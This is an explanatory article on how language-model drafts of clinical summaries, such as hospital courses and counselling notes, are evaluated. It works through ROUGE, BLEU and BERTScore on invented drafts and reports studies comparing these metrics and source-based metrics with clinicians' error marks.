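# Evaluating language models on clinical summaries: hospital courses, counselling sessions and the limits of comparison with a reference text

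## Clinical summaries and the terms used to judge them

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's care that lets another clinician continue that care without reading the whole record. Hospital doctors write one at the end of an admission, counsellors and psychotherapists after a session. Writing summaries takes time away from patients, and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can now draft them from notes or a transcript. At the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, doctors receive such drafts in the hospital's record system and must review and edit them (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*).

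A computer can measure how closely a model's draft resembles the summary a clinician wrote for the same patient, or clinicians can check the draft against the record and mark what is wrong or missing. The computer measurement is cheaper, but the two methods often give conflicting results, and much of the research on clinical summaries is about when and why they do.

### The hospital course

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care, usually a general practitioner or the physician of a nursing facility. In the United States, a federal rule (*42 CFR 482.24*) requires the summary to give the outcome of the stay, where the patient goes next and the provisions for follow-up care. The summary's narrative section, called the brief hospital course or just the "hospital course", describes what happened during the stay and why, along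 with any next steps.

In *What's in a Summary?*, Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) collected records of 109,726 admissions to Columbia University's hospital in New York between 2010 and 2014. The average admission had 18.7 notes, which the clinician condensed from about 11,800 tokens (roughly, words) to a summary of about 260. Long stays can produce hundreds of notes. Many are progress notes, which *FactEHR* (2024) defines as notes in which a physician sums up the past day and plans the next one. The notes are in date order, whereas most hospital courses are organised by medical problem, so the writer has to reorganise the material. Someone reading in date order would need to read 80% of the notes, on average, to encounter every medical concept in the summary.

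Doctors write hospital courses under pressure. Heavier caseloads and repeated handoffs between shifts encourage them to copy old passages into new notes without editing them, and hospital courses have become longer, more repetitive and less accurate, according to *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*.

A discharge summary is partly a list of jobs for the general practitioner. Klepacz, Long and colleagues (2026), in *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults*, examined the records of 263 patients aged 65 or over at seven English practices. In 160 cases the hospital had asked the practice to do something. There were 551 requests in all, 384 of them for changes to medication. The practices left 50 undone without recording a reason. Eight of those failures harmed seven patients, five of whom went back into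 hospital. Unclear requests and missing information were among the common causes, although the failures occurred in the practices and should not all be attributed to the hospital's writing. In one case the hospital's request for a test was unclear, the practice did not carry out the test, and the patient spent nine days in hospital with a repeat infection.

### The counselling summary

The reader of a counselling summary is often the counsellor who wrote it, preparing for the next session. The American Psychological Association's *Record Keeping Guidelines* (2007) say that records matter most when a long time passes between contacts or when the client moves to another professional. They list the date, the kind of service, what the psychologist did and some assessment of how the client is for each contact. Depending on the circumstances, the record may also cover current danger to the client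 or others and plans for later sessions. Guidance for counsellors in the New York State Education Department's *Documenting the Provision of Services* is firmer about danger, stating that an acceptable record includes the specific steps taken to assess and treat a risk such as suicide.

Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2022) broke the content down further in *Counseling Summarization using Mental Health Knowledge Guided Utterance Filtering*, labelling 12,900 utterances from 212 recorded sessions. "Symptom and history" covers what the therapist needs to assess the client's situation, for instance that the client has felt anxious since moving house. "Patient discovery" covers exchanges in which the therapist draws out the client's thoughts and circumstances. "Reflecting" covers the therapist's attempts to restate the client's story in other words or explore it through an imagined situation.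 Everything else, such as greetings and "yeah", is filler. Srivastava and colleagues say that a follow-up session depends partly on risk assessment, but none of their labels is reserved for it.

In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling*, Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) kept the three substantive labels and produced a separate summary for each label in each of 191 sessions. They write that counsellors use session notes to track progress and decide what to do next.

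### Source, reference and generated summary

An evaluation can draw on three texts. The source is the notes or transcript to be summarized. The reference is the human-written summary. The generated summary is the model's.

Comparing the generated summary with the reference is the cheapest option, because software can do it without medical knowledge. ROUGE and BLEU, the best-known scores, count shared words and word sequences, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. All three measure how closely the summary resembles one clinician's text.

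Comparing the generated summary with the source directly tests whether the summary describes the patient accurately. A clinician can make the comparison, but slowly. It can also be done with a source-based metric or an "LLM judge", a language model instructed to grade the summary.

Researchers less often make the remaining comparison, between reference and source, which shows whether the reference is good enough to judge other summaries against. Adams and colleagues call the hospital courses in their 2021 collection "silver-standard", and they cite a review in which 65% of discharge summaries omitted tests still pending at discharge and between 7% and 22% omitted the treatment or hospital course. If a model mentions a pending test that the doctor forgot, this does not raise its score on a reference-based metric and may lower it.

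The reliability of human ratings depends partly on which texts the raters could see. In the Groningen study, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries for "correctness" without the full patient record. They reported no fabricated content in the model's summaries, but without the record they could have missed a plausible invention.

### Faithfulness, completeness and three kinds of error

A summary is faithful to the extent that the source supports everything in it, and complete to the extent that it contains what its clinical reader needs from the source. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) treats both as conditions for using a summarisation tool safely. A reviewer can check faithfulness statement by statement, but checking completeness requires deciding what was relevant, and two competent doctors may decide differently.

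The clearest definitions of the errors come from emergency medicine. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had doctors check summaries of 100 visits by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, two OpenAI models in their 2023 versions. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- An inaccuracy misreports something that is in the source. One summary gave a positive result for the HINTS exam, an eye-movement test that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear disorder. The result in the note was negative.
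- A fabrication has no basis in the source. One summary included follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, and the note mentioned neither. Williams and colleagues use the more common word, hallucination.
- An omission leaves out something relevant. One summary lacked the measured pressure inside the patient's eye, and the reviewing physician judged that this could lead to permanent harm.

Williams and colleagues classify an error as an inaccuracy if the correct value appears anywhere in the source, meaning the model misreported it, and as a fabrication if it does not.

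Other studies use the words more loosely, which makes their counts hard to compare. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) to "severe". The paper classes this as a hallucination, but by the rule above it is an inaccuracy, because the right grade was in the notes. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a clinician also wrote "hallucination" when a summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well, so this too is an inaccuracy.

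Some fabrications in mental health notes are easy to miss. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a psychiatric clinician asked a patient about hearing voices, and the software that drafted the note wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". This is an acceptable translation into clinical language. If nobody had asked, the same phrase would be a fabrication, but it would still look like a routine negative finding.

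The term "missing" also needs care. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) asked clinicians to mark missing details, but only details about things the summary already mentioned. Their count would therefore exclude a diagnosis that the model left out altogether.

A summary can be faithful, in that the source supports every statement in it, and still be dangerous because of what it omits. Suppose a patient goes home after treatment for pneumonia while a blood culture is still in the laboratory. The draft summary correctly gives the diagnosis, antibiotic and discharge date but does not mention the culture. If the culture then grows a bacterium that the antibiotic does not kill, the general practitioner has no reason to look for the result. Pending tests do get lost in this way. *Following Up on Clinical Recommendations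 in Transitions from Hospital to Nursing Home* cites an older study at a New York teaching hospital in which 41% of patients with tests pending at discharge had at least one follow-up error. The counselling equivalent would be a note that accurately describes the client's sleep and trouble at work but omits that the client spoke of suicide.

Deleting a sentence from a summary almost never makes it less faithful, so a draft with only the patient's age and date of admission would get full marks for faithfulness. A faithfulness score on its own therefore favours short drafts. In Groningen the model's summaries averaged 124 words, while the physicians' averaged 204. Raters scored the two about equally for correctness but scored the model's lower for completeness. Of the 20 model summaries with the worst completeness scores, half left out the clinical course, which the section is meant to describe.

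### How researchers build a benchmark

Privacy limits which records researchers can get or share. The Columbia team could not release its collection. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this obstacle by using counselling videos from YouTube and similar platforms, though sessions that people agree to publish may not be typical. Removing identifying details from records can also cause errors. In the emergency department study, GPT-4 filled in blanked-out passages 15 times, more often than it made any other kind of fabrication. One of these errors, which might not have happened without the blanks, gave a patient with migraine a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, and received the highest harm score in the study.

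The next step is to separate the source notes from the reference, which is the doctor's own hospital course. Both are in the same record, and a model that could see the reference would copy it. The 2021 Columbia collection has admission, progress and consultation notes but no nursing notes or radiology reports, so the reference may include a fact the doctor took from an X-ray report that appears nowhere in the source.

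Researchers then filter the data, which tends to make the test easier. Williams and colleagues dropped notes of 3,500 tokens or more because GPT-3.5-turbo could not handle them. For their 2023 study, Adams and colleagues began with 339 admissions of patients from an HIV clinic and removed the top and bottom tenths by number of notes and by length of the reference. From the remaining 212 they drew 29, spread evenly across the range from mostly copied to mostly reworded summaries. Dropping the longest stays kept the clinicians' work manageable, but it also removed the stays that are hardest to summarize well.

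Researchers who train a model split the data into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model and a test set that they don't use until the end. Adhikary and colleagues used 131 counselling sessions for training, 21 for validation and 39 for testing. Researchers who only write instructions for an already trained model don't need a training set, but they still need separate cases for trying out the wording. Williams and colleagues used 100 visits for that and tested on another 100.

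Finally, the researchers choose metrics and recruit clinicians. The clinicians' time is the main constraint. Six of them needed about ten hours to annotate the 29 Columbia summaries, which were based on 703 notes. Once the same summaries have both metric scores and clinicians' marks, researchers can run a meta-evaluation, which tests whether the metric can stand in for the clinicians.

### Correlation and agreement

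Meta-evaluations usually report a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's uses only rank order. Neither shows whether the scores are equal. In *Mind Companion* (2026), a language model and eleven human raters graded the same ten pairs of therapist responses. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, but the model consistently gave higher marks than the human raters did. Such a grader may be good enough to rank two systems but still give a passing mark to work that a clinician would consider inadequate.

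A chance-corrected agreement coefficient measures how much raters agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, the best known, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two doctors each approve 95% of summaries at random, they will agree on about 90% of them, and kappa will be close to zero.

That example also shows why raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Williams and colleagues report that their reviewers initially agreed in 92% to 96% of judgements, without a correction for chance, but such figures are not hard to reach when errors are rare. Kappa, by contrast, can fall sharply because of a few disagreements when nearly all ratings are the same. Mehri and colleagues, whose ratings clustered at the top of a five-point scale, therefore used Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance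 agreement differently and gives partial credit when ratings are close. They obtained 0.87 for the model's total scores.

Clinicians do not always agree closely on the quality of a summary. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated generated hospital courses. The reliability of their ratings was moderate, and the confidence interval for completeness had a lower bound of 0.25. When surgeons differ this much, even a good metric will correlate only loosely with any one surgeon's ratings, so a low correlation does not by itself prove that the metric is bad.

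## How overlap metrics score a summary

Overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count only the words a summary shares with a reference text, while BERTScore also counts words of similar meaning. Researchers developed these scores for news summaries, translations and image captions and only later applied them to medicine. For example, *A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) uses all three to compare models that write hospital courses.

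The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a single sentence. Suppose the reference is this invented hospital course:

> Patient admitted with pneumonia, treated with ceftriaxone, no evidence of heart failure, discharged home on apixaban.

It has 16 words. Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, and apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. A model writes Draft A, which is identical except that it replaces "no evidence" with "clear evidence", so the patient now appears to have heart failure.

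### ROUGE

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of scores for the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large public test of summarisation programs. Grading the programs' output by hand, even on a few simple questions, would have taken more than 3,000 hours. The scores were meant to stand in for this manual grading, and ROUGE is short for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation".

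ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. The software counts the matches between draft and reference, and a word that occurs twice in the reference can match at most twice. Then:

- precision = matches ÷ number of words (or pairs) in the draft
- recall = matches ÷ number of words (or pairs) in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Draft A and the reference each have 16 words and share 15 of them, so Draft A's ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 15/16, or 0.94. Each text has 15 pairs of neighbouring words. Replacing "no" changes two of those pairs ("ceftriaxone no" and "no evidence"), so 13 of the 15 still match and ROUGE-2 is 0.87.

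ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the draft, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. For Draft A the series has 15 words, so ROUGE-L is also 0.94.

Lin's example shows how ROUGE-L can detect a difference in word order that ROUGE-2 misses. With the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares only the word pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L is 0.75 for the first sentence and 0.5 for the second, which reverses the roles. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it did not change when *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) shuffled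 the words of financial summaries.

Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall only, and at DUC he weighted ROUGE-L so heavily towards recall that precision no longer affected the score. This made sense because DUC set a target length, such as 100 words, so a program could not gain much by writing more. Hospital courses have no fixed length, so a model scored on recall alone could improve its score by padding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes both the original and an F1 version, which avoids this problem by including precision. The figures below are F1 scores.

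### BLEU

BLEU is two years older than ROUGE and was developed for machine translation. Developers of translation systems wanted to check the effect of each day's changes, but human evaluation could take weeks or months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, which measures how close a machine's translation comes to one or more professional translations of the same text.

BLEU is based on precision for sequences of one to four words, and it corrects for two flaws in that measure. The first is that repeating a word can inflate the score. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the machine's output is "the" seven times, every word of the output occurs in the reference, so single-word precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore caps the matches for each word at the number of times it occurs in a reference. "The" occurs twice, so precision drops to 2/7.

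The other loophole is brevity, since an output of only "of the" could have perfect precision. BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. With c as the length of the output and r as the length of the reference, BP is 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for sequences of one to four words. For Draft A these are 15/16, 13/15, 11/14 and 9/13. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and BLEU is 0.82. The changed word costs more here than in ROUGE-1 because it also breaks up the longer sequences around it. If any of the four precisions is zero, BLEU is zero.

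Papineni and colleagues added up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and they expected BLEU to match human judgement only on average. For example, BLEU heavily penalises a fluent phrase such as "East Asian economy" if every reference has "economy of East Asia". The single-sentence example here shows how the arithmetic works, but BLEU's inventors did not mean it to be used on single sentences.

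### Four drafts of one hospital course

Three more drafts show what else affects the scores. Draft B correctly paraphrases the reference in doctors' shorthand: "Pt was hospitalised for PNA and given Rocephin. CHF was ruled out. Went home taking Eliquis." "Pt" means patient, "PNA" pneumonia and "CHF" congestive heart failure. Rocephin and Eliquis are brand names of ceftriaxone and apixaban. Draft C is the reference without its last two words, "on apixaban". Draft D adds four words to the end of the reference, "blood cultures grew pneumococcus", a fact in the source that the doctor left out.

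| Draft | Words shared | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "clear evidence" of heart failure | 15 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| B: correct paraphrase | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C: anticoagulant missing | 14 | 14/14 | 14/16 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| D: true fact added | 16 | 16/20 | 16/16 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

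A clinician would accept B and D and reject A and C. ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU score A and C higher than B and D. ROUGE-2 scores D slightly higher than A, but B, the correct paraphrase, still ranks last with a score of zero.

One reason is that overlap metrics give every word the same weight. Draft C could lead a general practitioner to stop a drug that the patient needs. If the model had instead dropped the first two words, "Patient admitted", no reader would have missed them, but every score in the table would be the same as for Draft C. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, give a similar contrast from radiology, using two errors that each change one word. They class changing a "3-cm mass" to an "8-cm mass" as a clinically significant error and changing it to a "3-cm lesion" as an insignificant one.

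Overlap metrics weight all words equally, so an error that reverses the meaning of a sentence can count as a single wrong word. In a counselling note, for example, changing "client denied suicidal thoughts" to "client reported suicidal thoughts" replaces only one word. The penalty for such a change also shrinks as the summary grows. Hospital courses in the Columbia collection averaged about 260 tokens, and at that length one substituted word lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.004.

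Draft B scores poorly because the metrics give no credit for synonyms, and the only word it shares with the reference is "home". Lin also tested a version of ROUGE that reduces words to their stems, so that "treated" matches "treating", but this does not match "Eliquis" with "apixaban". Several references would help, since one might use the brand names. Papineni and colleagues scored their translations against two or more references, and Lin had up to four human summaries of the same material, but a patient's record normally contains only one hospital course to use as a reference.

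Draft D loses points because its four extra words have no match in the reference. If "pneumococcus" is changed to "staphylococcus", a different bacterium, the statement becomes a fabrication, but the scores stay the same. ROUGE and BLEU never use the source, so a useful addition and an invented one of the same length lower the scores equally. For the same reason, a model gets full credit for repeating any statement in the reference that the source does not support.

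*Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested many metrics by making deliberate changes to a summary. Adding unrelated sentences consistently lowered the overlap scores, as it should, but so did lengthening the prose, which should not have lowered them. Both happen because any word without a match in the reference text lowers precision, regardless of why the word is there.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrase. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same as the reference. They tested BERTScore on translations and image captions.

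BERTScore uses BERT, an early language model, or one of its relatives to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. Tokens used in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. The software compares every token in the reference with every token in the draft by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It then keeps the best match for each token and takes averages:

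- recall = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- precision = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the reference, y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the draft, and |x| and |y| are the number of tokens in each. F1 combines precision and recall as before.

This helps Draft B because "hospitalised" should be close to "admitted", and "Eliquis" may be close to "apixaban" if both names appeared often enough in the model's training data. Partial matches also reduce the penalty for Draft D's extra words, although there is still no source for checking either the true bacterium or the invented one.

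BERTScore can weight all tokens equally or by inverse document frequency, which makes a token count for more the fewer references contain it. The weight is −log(share of references containing the token). If 2% of the references mention apixaban, its weight is about 3.9, so recall would fall more sharply for Draft C than under equal weighting. If "no" occurs in 90% of the references, which is plausible for hospital courses, its weight is about 0.1. The word that separates Draft A from the truth then hardly counts towards recall, because the weight reflects how rare a word is rather than its clinical importance.

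Negation is a problem even without the weighting. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trace the problem to the underlying language models. They describe an experiment in which BERT had to fill in the category a thing belongs to and gave the same answer when the sentence contained "not". They also cite a test on only 20 sentence pairs in which BERTScore stayed high after one sentence in each pair was negated.

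*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in medical text by making controlled changes to reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. Reversing a negation lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, the same as a paraphrase meant to keep the meaning. Naming the wrong vertebral level lowered it by 5.3%. Superficial changes to the structure, such as adding a standard header, lowered it by 11.5%. The same paraphrase lowered BLEU by 14.2%, so BERTScore did penalise rewording less than BLEU.

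The way Palau and colleagues separate harmless changes from harmful ones is questionable. They count replacing "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion" as a paraphrase, though radiologists distinguish the two, and replacing "stenosis" with "narrowing" as an error, though stenosis means narrowing. The comparison between a reversed negation and an added header does not depend on these choices and is more damaging to the overlap metrics.

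There is less evidence on numbers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. The example came from a search for changes that BERTScore misses, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Anschütz and colleagues tested BLEURT, a related metric that also uses a BERT model, more systematically. On a test set of translations with planted errors, its sensitivity was 0.15 for a negation and 0.05 for a changed number, less than the 0.08 for putting the whole text in lower case. A version they trained on negated sentences scored 0.93 for negation but only 0.09 for numbers. Training can apparently improve a metric's detection of negation without doing much for its detection of a wrong dose or laboratory value.

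BERTScore does at least usually fall when an error is introduced. In *DEMETR* (2022), the source of those translations, BERTScore was higher for the original than for a copy with a verb in the wrong tense in 96.5% of cases, against 78.7% for BLEU. But that test compares two texts that differ only by the error. Two models' drafts of the same hospital course differ in hundreds of words, so a small drop in score for one reversed negation is easily lost among the effects of different phrasing.

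Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, measured how small these drops are in whole clinical notes. They work at Suki AI, a company whose software drafts notes from recorded consultations. They took 40 reference notes from a public collection, planted one defect at a time and scored each altered note against its original:

| Change to the note | Drop in ROUGE-1 | Drop in BERTScore |
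|---|---|---|
| Normal examination finding invented | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Patient's sex swapped | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Sentence from the assessment and plan moved into the history | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Reason for the visit rewritten as a wordy narrative | 0.030 | 0.023 |

Of the eleven defects, the wordy rewrite lowered both metrics the most, though it is mainly a fault of style. By comparison, deleting 15% of the words at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081. Suki AI was arguing for its own method of grading notes, so it had an interest in showing the older metrics at their worst. However, it released the altered notes, and the ROUGE figures are about what you would expect from the formula for small changes in a long text.

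BERTScore values are also hard to interpret because nearly all of them fall in a narrow band. Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the average score of randomly paired sentences and rescaling the result, which makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of systems. The scores Palau and colleagues report, which appear to be unadjusted, illustrate the problem. MAIRA-2 described clear lungs and a normal-sized heart when given an image of the lower spine, yet its average BERTScore for that type of image was 89.7 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for the best model.

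### The case for overlap metrics

These metrics remain in use despite criticism because they cost little to run and give the same result every time for the same texts and settings. A team training a model can score thousands of drafts after every change, which is the use Papineni and colleagues had in mind. Two papers' scores are comparable only if they used the same version of a metric with the same settings. Lin tested 17 versions of ROUGE, each with and without stemming, and BERTScore depends on which language model supplies the vectors.

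The original tests were also encouraging. Papineni and colleagues compared three commercial translation programs and two human translators. The programs had BLEU scores between 0.05 and 0.09 and the humans 0.19 and 0.26, which ranked the five in the same order as human judges did. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers, although this rests on only five systems, with a large gap between the machines and the humans.

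Lin found that ROUGE matched human scores more closely for summaries of one document than for summaries of several. For 100-word summaries of a single document, ROUGE-2 with one reference correlated with human scores at 0.84 in one year's data and 0.99 in the next. For 100-word summaries of several documents, the correlation for ROUGE-1 with one reference was only 0.48 to 0.66 over three years, though Lin suspected that these samples were too small to give stable results. A hospital course is closer to the second task, because it is written from many notes and compared with one reference.

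Ignoring stopwords (very common words such as "the") raised the multi-document range to 0.71–0.86. That setting is risky in medicine because many stopword lists include "no". With such a list, a draft with "evidence of heart failure" in place of "no evidence of heart failure" would get a perfect score.

The human scores in Lin's tests measured how much of one human-written summary the program's summary covered. A high correlation with these scores therefore means that counting shared words is a reasonable substitute for a person judging shared content. It is not evidence that the metric measures faithfulness, because the judges did not check the summaries against the source for errors.

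Overlap metrics can still help identify a model that has failed outright, though this depends on the metric. In the spine study, BLEU was close to zero for BiomedGPT and some versions of another model, VILA-M3, which Palau and colleagues take as a sign of degenerate output. On one set of images, ROUGE-L was nearly the same for the smaller BiomedGPT (10.4 out of 100) and ChatGPT-5.0 (11.6). Their METEOR scores, which also count synonyms as matches, were clearly different, at 5.5 and 21.3.

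The defence is much weaker for fluent models. They rarely produce gibberish or wander off the subject, and their remaining errors are often a few words long. An invented examination finding lowers the score by 0.016 and a correct paraphrase can lower it far more, so a lead of one or two hundredths is weak evidence that one fluent model is safer than another. MedGemma-27B and ChatGPT-5.0 had the best overall scores in the spine study, but they identified abnormal discs with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 56%, where 50% is chance. They were interpreting images, which is a different skill from summarising notes, but their text scores did not reveal the failure. Aali and colleagues found a similar gap on hospital courses, where metric scores were comparable but clinicians clearly preferred GPT-4's summaries.

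## The Columbia hospital-course study: metrics tested against clinicians' error marks

Unlike ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, source-based metrics compare a summary with the patient's notes, but they are only useful if they detect the errors that clinicians find. In 2023 Adams and colleagues tested this on hospital courses that a language model had written from Columbia University's records. The best metrics agreed moderately well with the clinicians, but much of that agreement seems to come from how much of each summary the model had copied from the notes.

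### How Columbia's doctors write hospital courses

The records come from the collection that Adams and colleagues assembled in 2021, which holds about 2.05 million notes on 68,936 patients. The average stay lasted 5.8 days. For their experiments they left out admissions with more than 20,000 tokens of notes (fewer than one in ten) and hospital courses longer than 500 tokens.

Doctors type only 18% of the text in a typical hospital note, according to a study cited in the Columbia paper. They copy 46% and import the other 36% from structured parts of the record, such as medication lists. In the Columbia notes, 23% of sentences exactly repeat an earlier one.

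Doctors mostly reword the patient's notes when they write the hospital course. About 83% of the words in an average hospital course belong to fragments that also occur in the notes, but 64% of those fragments are single words, which any two texts about the same patient would share, and another 25% are pairs. The remaining 11% are very long, and the longest usually opens the summary. Doctors tend to paste in an opening line from an earlier note that gives the patient's age, history and reason for admission, and then write the rest themselves.

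Hospital courses are denser than the notes, with medical terms making up 20.9% of their words compared with 14.1% in the notes. An average hospital course mentions 26 different medical concepts, while the notes mention 265, so the doctor leaves out roughly nine in ten. Repeated sentences are a poor guide to what the doctor will keep. LexRank, an older method that selects the sentences most similar to the rest of the text, scored 0.18 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.17 for sentences picked at random. Many of the repeated passages are names, dates and imported lists. Counting individual concepts works better, since doctors were more likely to include concepts that the notes mentioned more often.

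In one of their 2021 experiments, Adams and colleagues took each sentence of a reference and found the closest sentence in the patient's own notes and, separately, the closest sentence in *other* patients' hospital courses. Summaries assembled from the patient's own notes had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.52, while those assembled from other patients' hospital courses had 0.58. On ROUGE-2, the summaries from the patient's own notes scored slightly higher, at 0.31 against 0.29. No real system could select sentences this way, because doing so requires the reference. But the result suggests that a good part of the overlap between two hospital courses comes from their shared style rather than from information about the patient.

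### What the clinicians marked

In the 2023 study, Adams and colleagues trained the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), a 2020 model designed for long texts, on about 82,000 Columbia admissions. LED accepts up to 16,384 tokens, but the average admission in the training set was longer, so a smaller model first picked the 100 sections of the notes that seemed most relevant. This smaller model was trained to predict how much each section's wording would overlap with the reference, so it could leave out an important fact that was worded unusually.

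All 29 test admissions were of patients from the HIV clinic, who often have several other conditions and complicated stays. LED's summaries contained 245 sentences in total. Two attending physicians, a fellow and three residents checked the summaries against the notes, using software that let them search the notes by section, word or medical concept.

The researchers had tried asking for one verdict per sentence, but many sentences contained too many facts for that. Instead they highlighted "summary elements" for the clinicians to judge. These were diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and actions such as "discharged to home", and the average summary had 27 of them. For each element, the clinician first checked whether the notes mentioned it at all and then chose a label:

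- **Not in notes:** the notes do not mention the element. This is a fabrication.
- **Incorrect details:** the notes mention it, but the summary misreports something about it. This is an inaccuracy. It includes wrong doses and dates, and drugs linked to the wrong condition.
- **Missing details:** the summary leaves out something about the element, and a reader could get a misleading picture of the stay as a result. This covers only some omissions.
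- **No visible mistake.**

The clinicians also recorded the severity of incorrect and missing details. They marked an error as critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment, and as minor otherwise.

These marks are more informative than a single score for the whole summary, or than the time a doctor needs to correct a draft, because they record where each error is and what kind it is. A weakness is that Adams and colleagues do not report how often two clinicians gave the same element the same label. They describe the difference between critical and minor errors as very subtle, and say the reasons for it were often specific to the patient.

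### The errors

| Label | Per summary | Share of elements | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect details | 2.86 | 11% | 57% |
| Missing details | 0.93 | 3% | 37% |
| Not in notes | 1.03 | 4% | not graded |
| Any error | 4.83 | 18% | – |

The average summary thus had nearly five errors. About two of them were critical, even without counting fabrications, which the clinicians did not grade.

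Many of the incorrect details arose when LED joined facts that did not belong together. In one summary it wrongly connected a urinary catheter with a measured volume of 500 cc. Details were often missing because LED did not connect facts from different places in the notes. A summary included a patient's admission to the infectious disease service but left out the reason, which was spitting up blood.

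Text copied exactly from a patient's notes can also be an error. One summary repeated the phrase "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, but by the time of discharge the patient was gravely ill and the advice no longer applied.

The error rate rose towards the end of the summaries. LED's summaries usually began with the patient's history and diagnoses, then covered procedures and finally instructions for after discharge. Adams and colleagues suggest that the model may get worse as its output gets longer, or that the change of topic may be responsible. The 2021 findings suggest another possible reason. Doctors often paste in the opening and write the rest, so a model trained on their hospital courses may have learned to copy at the start and reword later, and rewording gives it more chances to make errors. The pattern is unfortunate because the next doctor has to act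 on the instructions at the end.

### The source-based metrics

To compare metrics with the clinicians, Adams and colleagues calculated an error rate for each sentence, the share of its elements with any error. A sentence with four elements, one of them wrong, has an error rate of 0.25. They then calculated Pearson's correlation between these rates and each metric's scores across the 245 sentences. A good metric gives lower scores to sentences with higher error rates, and they report the strength of this negative correlation as a positive number.

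The metrics work in different ways:

- **BARTScore** measures how predictable the summary sentence is, given text from the source. BART is a language model, and the version with the best result had been trained to summarise news articles. If x is the source text and y₁, y₂, … yₘ are the tokens of the summary sentence, the score is (1/m) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x). A sentence that repeats the source is easy to predict and scores high.
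- **CTC** (short for "compression, transduction, creation") estimates how many of the summary's tokens are fake. Its training data consist of human-written summaries in which another language model has replaced some of the phrases, and the metric learns to pick out the replacements.
- **Entailment metrics** use a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, the main one in the study, compares the summary sentence with each source sentence separately and combines the results.
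- **BERTScore** becomes a source-based metric if the software matches the summary's tokens with those of the notes instead of the reference. Adams and colleagues used its precision.

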